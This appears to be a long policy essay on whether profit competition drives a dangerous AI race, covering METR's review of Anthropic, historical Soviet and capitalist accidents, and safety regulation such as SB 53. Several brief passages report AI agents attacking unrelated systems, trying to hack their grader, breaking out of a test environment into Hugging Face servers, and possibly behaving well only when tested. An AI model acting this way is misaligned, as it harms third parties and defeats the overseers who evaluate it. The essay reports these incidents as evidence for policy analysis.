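The share of computing power that a company gives to safety would be better evidence than the wording of its policies, because compute is scarce and every department wants it. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. It broke up the team less than a year later, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead it, complained when he left about having to struggle for compute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing risks and informing the public about them, which could mean 5 percent or 40. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals.

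The best outside look at a frontier developer so far comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

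METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

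The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out after Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had left things out. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That could be trade secrets or knowledge that would speed up a dangerous race, so commercial and safety motives would lead to the same redactions.

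The redactions mattered in at least one case. Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a danger threshold. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it said the speedup might plausibly exceed a factor of 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already. An earlier METR review (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the same risk.

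Anthropic's public wording was more reassuring than its private wording, as one would expect from a company with something to sell. But Anthropic did not cover this up, since it showed METR the private version and let METR publish the disagreement. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

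On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A listing can be expected to increase the pressure on a company to move fast, because it adds shareholders who want a return. In this case it also led to a disclosure, because a company that sells shares has to tell buyers about serious risks, and it does so in a document that the public can also read.

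### Resignations and firings

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, saying that the two largest AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Akrawi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, presents the resignation as a case of private owners imposing collective risks. Evan Hubinger, who has stayed at Anthropic and leads its alignment science, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent but judged current models low-risk, according to a Center for AI Safety newsletter of September 2026.

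David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to, Digital Market Reports wrote that month.

OpenAI announced on October 9 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to the Associated Press. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

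Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. Coxon's and Robinson's departures are weak evidence about motives, since unhappy people leave every kind of organisation, including government departments. The firings are more relevant to the race. A company with valuable secrets has a reason to punish leaks even if its managers care about safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find it harder to pace themselves when they can hide what they have built.

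### Evidence of restraint

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale because of its hacking ability, and gave access only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, found in June that the model was much better at exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic's warning was not just marketing. Anthropic gave up some sales for about two months, until it released a model of the same class with extra safeguards.

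Anthropic showed real restraint in limiting the release, but it gave up little by doing so. A wave of cyberattacks would have ruined its reputation, and the limited release impressed the large organisations it wants as customers. Holding back a release also doesn't slow development. Tom's Hardware described an internal test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, while Mythos Preview, which was not released to the public, increased it about 52-fold.

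In a September 2026 essay, Amodei calls on developers to slow down, and accepts that competition for profit can increase the danger by driving down safety standards. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worries that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

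The essay proposes three steps. Anthropic commits itself to the first, giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The other two, a common pace for companies in democracies and then a global agreement, require other companies and governments to act. Amodei proposed laws for this in November. Anthropic did not promise to slow down alone. METR's estimate of doubled progress covers the weeks before and after the essay appeared.

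Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice "commercial advantage", and in Gan's model companies that care only about money also prefer a slow pace that binds everyone. The essay therefore isn't quite an admission against Anthropic's interest. Anthropic's unilateral offer to give METR access is better evidence of sincerity, because the company could have kept METR out and avoided an embarrassing disagreement.

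### Profit, mission or fear of China

Nearly all of this conduct has at least three possible explanations. A company may weaken a safety promise to protect its revenue, because it believes it is the most responsible developer and must stay at the frontier to do any good, or because it fears that China will develop powerful AI first. Amodei's essay touches on all three, mentioning commercial success, the duty to show that careful development is possible, and the danger of leaving AI to authoritarian powers.

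A company's motives may matter less than they seem to, because even a company that wants to save the world needs capital, chips and staff, and loses them if it falls behind. Venkatesh's decent chief executive faces the same pressure. If Anthropic weakened its promise for idealistic reasons, that supports the claim that competition is dangerous but counts against the claim that greedy owners are the problem.

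Fear of China would matter more, because it would persist even if the United States ended capitalism. But the clause in OpenAI's written policy applies to any frontier developer, and Anthropic's promises to delay apply to any competitor, whether American or Chinese. If China were the main reason, the companies would probably promise caution towards each other and make an exception only for foreign rivals. Antitrust law may partly explain why they haven't, since Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult.

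Better evidence could show whether a company is motivated by profit, fear of China or its stated mission. If the share of compute it gives to safety drops after a domestic rival's successful launch or after its own stock market listing, profit is the more likely explanation. If the share drops only after Chinese advances, fear of China is more likely. A company is probably sincere about its mission if it gains a clear lead and then gives up revenue to do months of safety work, or if it supports rules that would slow the whole industry below its most profitable pace.

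Internal records would be even more useful, especially those in which staff asked for a delay and managers explained why they refused. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backs a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic for what it knows. But even complete records from OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't show how organisations with no investors handled dangerous technology, which is the most important comparison.

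## Whether economies without private owners take fewer risks

When Lovely shared the Jacobin article online, one reader objected that the Soviet Union had no capitalists and still built nuclear and biological weapons. The reader noted that in 1980 the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its GDP on research and development than the United States did. It was apparently no more careful, given the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 and the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986. The reader expected the Chinese state to push AI forward with or without markets, for security, control and growth.

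Lovely agreed that socialist societies would also feel strong pressure to build very capable AI, but thought that governments have more reasons to hesitate. A company can raise its profits enormously by automating labour, but a government also has to think about stability and popular support, which such AI might damage. A government is also more likely to pay to reduce a risk to its whole population, whereas a company would leave that cost to others. Lovely also pointed out that the leading AI developers are all companies.

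Another reader suggested that investors buy a lot of chips because they keep the profits, while an official who spent a fifth of national income on chips would personally gain little more than anyone else. The first reader then conceded that capitalism probably speeds up AI development, but thought the difference too small to make the economic system the main issue.

Lovely's point about harm is right for a government that answers to the people at risk. But a dictator, like the thousand owners in the earlier example, is in much the same position of having a lot to gain from a dangerous technology and only one life to lose. Even a US government that answered perfectly to its own citizens would consider only about 4 percent of the people an extinction would kill. So public ownership makes decision-makers take the harm into account only to the extent that the people who would suffer it have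 a say.

### A weapons programme without shareholders

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the US programme to develop biological weapons. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that Soviet leaders secretly decided at about the same time to develop such weapons. They wanted to use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses that worked better as weapons than natural ones. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty that bans biological weapons. A year later it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug organisation, to develop them.

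The Federation of American Scientists' page *Biological Weapons* puts the workforce of the whole Soviet biological weapons programme at 25,000 to 32,000 at its peak, more than any other country's. In *Biohazard*, Alibek, who was Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan and says that nearly every important government institution took part, including the ministries of health and agriculture. Western governments learned the programme's full size only when senior scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992.

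Nobody made a profit from this work, but some of the scientists behaved rather like entrepreneurs. Soviet biology had fallen behind the West's, and Zilinskas writes that Soviet scientists chose to "play the military card" to bring genetic engineering into the country. They got their laboratories by offering the generals a weapon. This supports the view that researchers under socialism would still compete for budgets and prestige.

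In early April 1979, workers at a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, and nobody replaced it. The machines ran for several hours without a filter, and anthrax leaked out. Workers had already complained about clogged filters and neglected maintenance. The official count was 96 cases and 66 deaths, but the true number is unknown because the secret police reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, according to Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026) in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*.

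Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat. They falsified the date of the first cases and gave families false reports of how their relatives had died. The military didn't tell local health authorities about the accident, and Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* suggests that doctors might have saved more people if they had known. US intelligence analysts reviewed satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring and found evidence of roadblocks, decontamination trucks and a visit by the defence minister, according to the National Security Archive. Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident thirteen years after it happened. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) then settled the cause by mapping the victims, most of whom had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

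A flu outbreak two years earlier may have been a far worse accident. A strain of H1N1 that had died out among humans reappeared in northeast China in May 1977, then in the Soviet Union, and then spread around the world. It was genetically close to viruses from 1949 and 1950, as if it had been frozen since. Dhawan and colleagues attribute the outbreak to a laboratory accident, perhaps during work on a vaccine. Chinese and Soviet virologists denied this. Estimates of the deaths vary widely. If the laboratory explanation is right, the worldwide epidemic most likely began in a laboratory in a country with almost no private companies.

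The Soviet Union proposed the worldwide campaign against smallpox in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. A planned economy thus helped pay for the eradication of smallpox, a public good of the kind that Venkatesh says markets neglect, but the same government also grew the virus as a weapon.

### Targets, secrecy and weak regulators

In April 1986, operators at Chernobyl were running a safety test on a type of reactor that became unstable at low power. Its control rods, which should slow the reaction, could briefly speed it up as they went in. Soviet specialists had seen this happen at another power station in 1983, but the operators at Chernobyl didn't know. The explosion and radiation sickness killed about 30 people within months, and a UN-backed estimate put the eventual deaths among the most exposed people at up to 4,000. The authorities waited about a day and a half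 to evacuate the nearest town, and told the world about the accident only after a Swedish power station detected the fallout.

Secrecy caused much of the harm at Sverdlovsk and Chernobyl, but planning also gave managers a reason to take risks. A Soviet manager's bonus depended largely on meeting an output target. Stopping the machines to change a filter reduced output, while harm to the neighbours didn't count against the target. That harm was an externality, as it would be for a private company, except that the manager was judged on tonnes produced instead of profit. Fines did little to correct this, because an enterprise that ran out of money could expect the state to give it more. The economist János Kornai called this a soft budget constraint. Another problem was that inspectors worked for the same government that wanted the output.

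Pollution shows the effect of these incentives in ordinary years. In the late 1980s, East Germany emitted about 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, more than ten times as much per person as West Germany. The gap per unit of output was even wider because East Germans produced less. This was partly because East Germany had little fuel apart from dirty brown coal. But West Germany had itself emitted about 3 million tonnes in 1980, and it eliminated most of that after a 1983 regulation required large power stations to clean their exhaust gases but left their ownership unchanged.

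Capitalist countries have had similar failures under the same conditions. The worst hazardous waste problems in the United States are at the Department of Energy's nuclear sites, according to Davies and Probst's *Regulating Government*. Many of those sites made material for bombs, and for decades their officials had production goals to meet, worked in military secrecy and largely regulated themselves. This suggests these conditions, rather than socialism as such, cause most of the damage.

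Private owners have also caused disasters. In April 1955 Cutter Laboratories, a California company, sold polio vaccine that contained live virus. Dhawan and colleagues count 164 cases of severe paralysis and 10 deaths. The US government had licensed the vaccine within a day, under political pressure, and relied on manufacturers to check their own batches. The Fukushima nuclear plant also belonged to a private company. In 2008 the company calculated that a tsunami could rise far above the plant's defences, but it had not raised them when one struck in 2011. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015) puts the damage at $166 billion and the immediate deaths from the evacuation at 573 or more.

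The Cutter vaccine was off the market by April 27, about two weeks after the first injections, because doctors reported the cases and officials acted on them. The Soviet government was still denying the anthrax leak years later. But accidents under capitalism aren't always made public either. Another company, Wyeth, made vaccine that caused 37 cases of polio, and the report on them stayed confidential.

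### The defence that these were dictatorships

Many socialists would say that none of this counts against them, because the Soviet Union was a dictatorship under constant military threat. They want an economy that the public controls, which the Soviet Union never had. Much of this is true. A free press could have exposed the clogged filters, and an elected government that poisoned a city and lied about it would probably have lost the next election.

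The Soviet Union also had real reasons to fear germs. Zilinskas traces its interest in them to the wars and epidemics of the early twentieth century, including 20 to 30 million cases of typhus between 1918 and 1922. In the late 1960s the United States ran a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a secret biological weapons programme. According to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the historians Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake" because it may have convinced Soviet leaders that the Americans had never stopped work on such weapons.

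Even if the defence is right, abolishing private ownership would not itself make people safer. If the trouble came from dictatorship, then free elections, courts and a free press would prevent it, and some capitalist countries already have all three. If it came from military threat, ending capitalism in one country would leave the threat in place. A socialist can answer that democracy works properly only without rich owners, because they corrupt elections and the press. That is a better argument, but it is about political power, not how planners treat risk.

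The Soviet case also can't show that a democratic planned economy would be reckless. No country has had one long enough to tell, and proposed designs differ widely.

### Public and private owners under the same law

Comparing public and private owners within one country avoids some of these problems, because they have the same government, press and laws. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) made this comparison for two US environmental laws. They studied 3,102 power plants (11 percent publicly owned) and 1,009 hospitals (18 percent publicly owned) that were subject to the Clean Air Act between 2000 and 2011. They also studied 4,277 water utilities (89 percent publicly owned) that were subject to the Safe Drinking Water Act between 2010 and 2013. Their statistical models controlled for factors such as size, past violations, local poverty, state and year.

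| What Konisky and Teodoro measured | Public owners compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Power plant or hospital out of compliance during the year | 9% more likely |
| Power plant or hospital listed as a high-priority violator | 20% more likely |
| Water utility's health violations | 14% more |
| Water utility's failures to test or report | 29% more |
| Fine for a power plant or hospital that broke the rules | 20% less likely |

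Konisky and Teodoro explain this through politics. A private firm can often pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise the money. Regulators can fine a firm or even close it, but fining a public hospital takes money from the people they are meant to protect, and they cannot realistically close the US Navy. Public bodies also have allies in the legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that broke environmental law, and Congress then gave it an exemption.

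The differences are real but small. About 11 percent of the power plants and hospitals were out of compliance in an average year, so a 9 percent increase adds only about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large polluter, public ownership no longer had a statistically significant effect. Public bodies may also end up with the hardest cases, such as a hospital that no company wants to run, and the models can't fully adjust for that. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) quotes Konisky saying that privatisation is "not the only solution" and that governments could give public agencies more help and stronger incentives to comply.

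The failures to test and report are probably the most relevant result for AI, because AI safety rules rely heavily on developers testing their models and reporting what they find. Forgetting to take water samples is the managers' fault, whereas a utility may break a health limit because its river is dirty. The gap between public and private owners was widest on testing and reporting. The study suggests that a public AI laboratory would obey safety rules slightly less well than a company, but it can't show whether the laboratory would race less, because a water utility has no rival to beat.

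Nuclear power is a closer comparison to AI, because one bad accident matters more than a thousand small ones. From the late 1990s, US electricity companies sold about half of the country's reactors to firms that had to compete on price. Some officials feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at those reactors with the change at the reactors that weren't sold, which removes any trend common to both. The sold reactors generated more electricity and seem to have become safer. They had fewer fires, fewer malfunctions that forced a sudden change in power and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation.

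Hausman thinks the profit motive improved safety. A running reactor costs little to operate and earns a lot, so an owner who sells at market prices loses a lot of money every day that a safety problem keeps it shut down. A utility whose regulated prices only covered its costs had less to lose from a shutdown.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, later corrected several problems with the data and methods behind this result and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. It seems that competition didn't visibly make the reactors more dangerous, and that nobody knows whether it made them safer.

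The comparison is also weak evidence about public ownership, because most of the sellers were private companies too, with monopolies and regulated prices. Hausman warns that the risk of a catastrophe can't be measured directly and that the result depends on a strict regulator with the power to shut down unsafe plants. Without such a regulator, a profitable reactor with a worn-out valve would keep running. AI companies are closer to operating without such a regulator, because a company that skips a test usually loses no revenue.

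### Would socialist states race each other?

In 1916 Lenin argued that capitalism makes wars between great powers inevitable. In his account, big companies and banks run out of profitable investments at home, so they get their governments to seize markets and colonies. Because the powers grow at different speeds, any division of the world soon stops matching their strength, and they fight to divide it again. If this is right, ending capitalism everywhere would end both the arms race and the commercial race in AI.

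Lenin was writing during a war between capitalist empires, before any socialist state existed. Later conflicts between socialist states are evidence against his theory. In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over a small uninhabited island in a border river, and dozens died. Both countries had nuclear weapons. That August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites, and in October Chinese leaders left Beijing because they feared a strike. In December 1978 Vietnam invaded Cambodia, which was also under communist rule. China invaded Vietnam two months later, and by most estimates tens of thousands of people died within about four weeks.

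One could defend Lenin by saying that capitalism is only one cause of war, or that these states armed themselves against capitalist powers and then used the weapons on each other. Both are possible, but neither is a reason to expect socialist states to trust each other with AI. Some Marxists reply that the Soviet Union and China were "state capitalist", but under Venkatesh's definition they were command economies, not capitalist ones. If they do count as capitalist, no large country has ever been socialist, and there is still no evidence that socialism brings peace.

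Communist states fought each other mostly over territory, security and leadership of the communist world. Each would have had reason to want to get powerful AI first. Established democracies have very rarely fought each other, and nearly all of them have been capitalist, so a country's form of government seems to predict peace better than who owns its factories.

### China's AI companies and the state

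Lovely's critic describes Chinese AI as an industry that mostly follows priorities set by the state. In 2017 the state published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in 2025 it created an AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan and told officials to spread AI through the economy. Companies must register public chatbots with the internet regulator, which mainly checks what the chatbots say about politics.

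But companies build the models. DeepSeek belongs to the founder of a hedge fund. Alibaba, a private online retailer, announced in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan on computing and AI over three years, more than six times the size of the state's AI fund. Two start-ups, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. These firms compete for customers, staff and chips much as American ones do. The Chinese AI industry is largely capitalist by Venkatesh's two conditions, though the state can overrule the owners whenever it wants.

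In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from listing its shares two days before trading was due to start, and in 2021 the government banned most profit-making school tutoring. This supports Lovely's claim that governments sometimes put stability above profit. But growth slowed, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping invited technology founders to a meeting and encouraged them to expand. There is no public sign that Beijing has ever told a company to hold back a model because it might cause a catastrophe. Beijing has more power over its AI companies than Washington has over American ones, but it has used that power mainly to control what the models say and to get more people to use them.

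China is poor evidence for either side of the debate. Private companies do most of its AI work, so we can't learn from it what AI would look like without capitalism. But it does show that a government can have enormous power over private owners and still want them to develop AI quickly.

Lovely is also right that no planned economy has built a leading AI model, but the main reason is that hardly any are left. The Soviet Union fell far behind in computers, and from around 1970 it largely copied American ones. It kept up much better in nuclear weapons and rockets, where its leaders thought the survival of the state was at stake. A planned economy might therefore develop AI slowly while its leaders saw it as office equipment, then speed up once they saw it as a weapon. Governments now talk about AI mostly as a weapon, so planning would probably delay it much less than it might once have.

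### How much of the race each system would leave

Different systems remove different parts of the race:

| Who runs AI development | Competition at home | Rivalry between states | Who could stop a reckless project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies with weak rules | For profit, investors and staff | Remains | Mostly the company itself |
| Private companies under one strict safety rule | For profit, within the rule | Remains unless other states join | An independent regulator |
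| Worker cooperatives in a market | For customers, with less pressure from investors | Remains | Members and any regulator |
| Planners in a dictatorship | For budgets and promotion | Remains | The leadership, often in secret |
| Planners in a democracy | For budgets and promotion | Remains | Voters, courts and the press |

Competition for budgets is probably milder than competition for investors, because a laboratory director who loses a budget usually keeps a salary, while a company that loses its investors may go out of business. The economic system could therefore matter a great deal for slow disempowerment, and a critic who claims that it hardly matters goes too far.

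The race between states would continue after private ownership ended, unless all the leading AI powers changed together and trusted each other more than the communist governments in Moscow and Beijing did in 1969. Suppose four American companies are racing one Chinese developer, and the United States puts its four under one planner. In the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, with enmity at its highest, the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 50 percent. Most of that gain comes from having fewer rivals, and a law that made the four companies move at one pace could achieve much the same. The remaining 50 percent comes from two governments that fear each other, and governments can hide what they are building for a long time, as the Soviet Union did with its germ programme.

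## Safety rules, testing and licensing

A law can keep rival AI companies to the same pace only if it applies to all of them and somebody enforces it. Governments have written many safety laws for aircraft, drugs, factories and chemicals, which provide a long record of what works, but nobody has replaced a capitalist economy to make a technology safer.

### The parts of a safety regime

US law requires every company that wants to sell a new airliner to show that the design meets published standards, for instance that the plane can still fly after an engine fails. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks the evidence, using both its own engineers and employees of the maker whom it authorises to act for it. If the evidence falls short, the FAA withholds its certificate and the plane can't carry passengers. The FAA can also ground a plane after certifying it, and fine a company that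 breaks the rules.

An AI safety law has to settle which developers it covers, what they must test, who checks the results, which results stop a model and what happens to a company that cheats. Many AI laws settle only some of these questions. Suppose a company finds that its new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus in one attempt out of ten. Under a disclosure rule, the company must publish that result but may still release the model. Under a mandatory standard of, say, one success in a thousand attempts, the release would be illegal, but the company first judges for itself whether the model complies, and the state has to catch violations afterwards. Under prior approval, the company can't release the model until an agency agrees that it is safe enough.

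When a product needs approval before it can be sold, doubts about its safety can keep it off the market. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, didn't know that it harmed unborn babies, but she found the safety evidence thin and kept asking for more. While the company waited, doctors abroad worked out that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide and 17 in the United States, where the company had handed out samples. Such caution also delays good medicines, and some patients die waiting for them.

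Prior approval also changes the financial incentive. Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a day and proper tests take 30 days. Skipping the tests brings in an extra $300 million, so a $1 million fine won't deter anyone, even if the state catches every offender. If the model has to stay off the market until it passes, the company gains nothing by skipping them. It is then like Hausman's reactor owners, who lost money every day that a safety problem kept their reactors shut down.

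### Safer companies with the same owners

Inspectors usually visit the most dangerous workplaces, so simply comparing inspected workplaces with others would make inspections look harmful. California avoided this problem by choosing some workplaces in hazardous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the state could have chosen but didn't. The inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower compensation costs, Levine (2012) told a congressional committee. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages, sales or firms' survival.

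Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes the three economists' next study, of a federal programme that sends inspectors to workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. The economists reported in 2023 that each inspection had prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a reduction of about 9 percent. This is unusually good evidence that a government can change how private firms behave. However, the effect is modest, and the inspectors knew what to look for, such as a saw without a guard. Nobody knows how to inspect a neural network and tell that it will misbehave later.

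Airline safety has improved much more. Worldwide, one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, according to the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett. That makes flying about 39 times safer. In 1978 the United States stopped controlling fares and routes but kept its safety rules. Airlines cut costs aggressively and several went bankrupt, but flying continued to get safer. So fiercer competition for profit doesn't have to cause more deaths if every competitor faces the same safety rules.

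Regulators helped make flying safer by making sure that every airline learned from each crash. Independent investigators publish the cause, and the FAA can then order all airlines to make the repair, including those that have never had an accident. Jet engines, radar and flight simulators also helped, and airlines had their own reason to prevent crashes, because a crash scares away customers.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 did something similar for a whole industry. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. Capitalist and communist countries agreed to cut production and to stop trading the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Rich countries later paid much of the cost of the switch for poor ones. DuPont, the largest producer, had fought regulation for years. It dropped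 its opposition in 1986, when it was developing substitutes that it could expect to sell if everybody had to give up CFCs. Countries have since phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals that the treaty controls, and UN-backed scientists expect most of the ozone layer to recover by around 2040.

Some producers broke the ban on CFCs. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell again soon afterwards. Secret CFC production is easier to detect than a secret AI model because CFCs, unlike AI models, show up in air samples taken thousands of miles away.

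### Boeing and the climate

Regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX before it entered service, but crashes still killed 346 people. In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to a more efficient Airbus, so it put bigger engines on its old 737 instead of designing a new plane. The engines changed how the plane handled, and Boeing added software that could push the nose down by itself, based on a single sensor's readings. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if its pilots needed the training. The pilots' manual didn't explain the software.

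The FAA had let Boeing employees approve much of the design on its behalf. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about how the software worked. The first crash, in October 2018, killed 189 people. That December, the FAA estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. The second crash, in March 2019, killed 157 people. China and the European Union grounded the plane before the FAA did.

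Boeing behaved as the race models predict a company that has fallen behind will, and approval failed to stop it because the FAA relied on Boeing's own employees. An AI regulator would be tempted to rely on company employees too, since most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. The system did correct itself, but only after two crashes. The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months, and Congress tightened the rules on delegation.

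Efforts to limit greenhouse gases failed in a different way. Nearly every government agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous warming, yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 38 billion in 2024. Fossil fuels were harder to limit than CFCs, which were mostly made by a handful of companies that could sell something else. Almost every business in the world burned fossil fuels, the alternatives were expensive, and most of the harm would fall on other people decades later. Progress came faster once substitutes got cheap. The European Union's emissions were more than a third below their 1990 level by 2023, helped by a price on carbon and a steep fall in the cost of solar panels.

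### Is AI more like ozone or the climate?

Regulation has worked best when few companies caused the problem, people could see the harm, a cheap substitute existed, and regulators could learn from repeated failures. AI meets the first condition, since only a handful of companies train the most capable models.

The harm has become easier to see. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed what it called an unprecedented incident, in which two of its models broke out of a test environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. But a failure can be reported only if somebody notices it, and a model that behaved well in tests because it recognised them would show no failure to report.

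Customers can use last year's model as a cheap substitute for the newest one, but developers have no substitute for being ahead. In this respect AI is closer to fossil fuels than to CFCs, because DuPont could make money from the replacement for CFCs, while an AI company that accepts a slower pace mostly just earns later.

The chance to learn from repeated trials is the hardest condition to meet. Regulators can learn from most misuse and from small accidents, but they could not correct their rules after an AI system took lasting control. To prevent that, they would have to act on tests, near misses and theory. The ozone treaty gives some hope, because governments signed it before scientists had settled what was causing the hole over Antarctica.

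In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to act in this way. They rely on the human right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the harm may be irreversible. Their legal claim is optimistic, because no court can make Washington or Beijing comply. The precautionary principle is still sensible, since waiting for proof is a good policy only when mistakes can be corrected.

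The usual objection to early rules is that they will target the wrong danger. Amodei (2026) says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that this is why Anthropic at first supported only disclosure laws. In 2023 and 2024 the company couldn't tell what form the risks would take, so it wanted laws that would collect evidence for stricter ones later. That was reasonable, but by June 2026 Amodei thought there was enough evidence and called for an AI version of the FAA, with power to block or reverse releases. The AI laws now in force in the United States are still mostly disclosure laws.

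### The laws in force

California passed SB 53 in 2025, a year after its governor vetoed the stricter SB 1047. Its main duties apply to developers of very large models with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare credits this threshold with sparing smaller developers. These large companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish test results when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue and a trivial share for the largest.

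*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law has companies design the precautions and disclose the evidence for them because they know the most about their own models. The state then checks what they say. The report says California still needs better ways to test models and to learn about serious incidents. The state can check whether a company has kept its promises, but it can't demand better promises or stop a model.

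SB 53 covers models that companies use internally, and requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use. But its incident reporting requirements are narrow. California said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. It also covers some cases of models deceiving their developers, but only outside tests designed to provoke deception. If a regulator hears only about accidents with casualties, it won't know about most near misses, which are the incidents an AI regulator would most need to learn from.

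Employees could fill some of these gaps by reporting dangers. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group the law protects. The main protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer outside that role who happens to discover a problem may not be protected.

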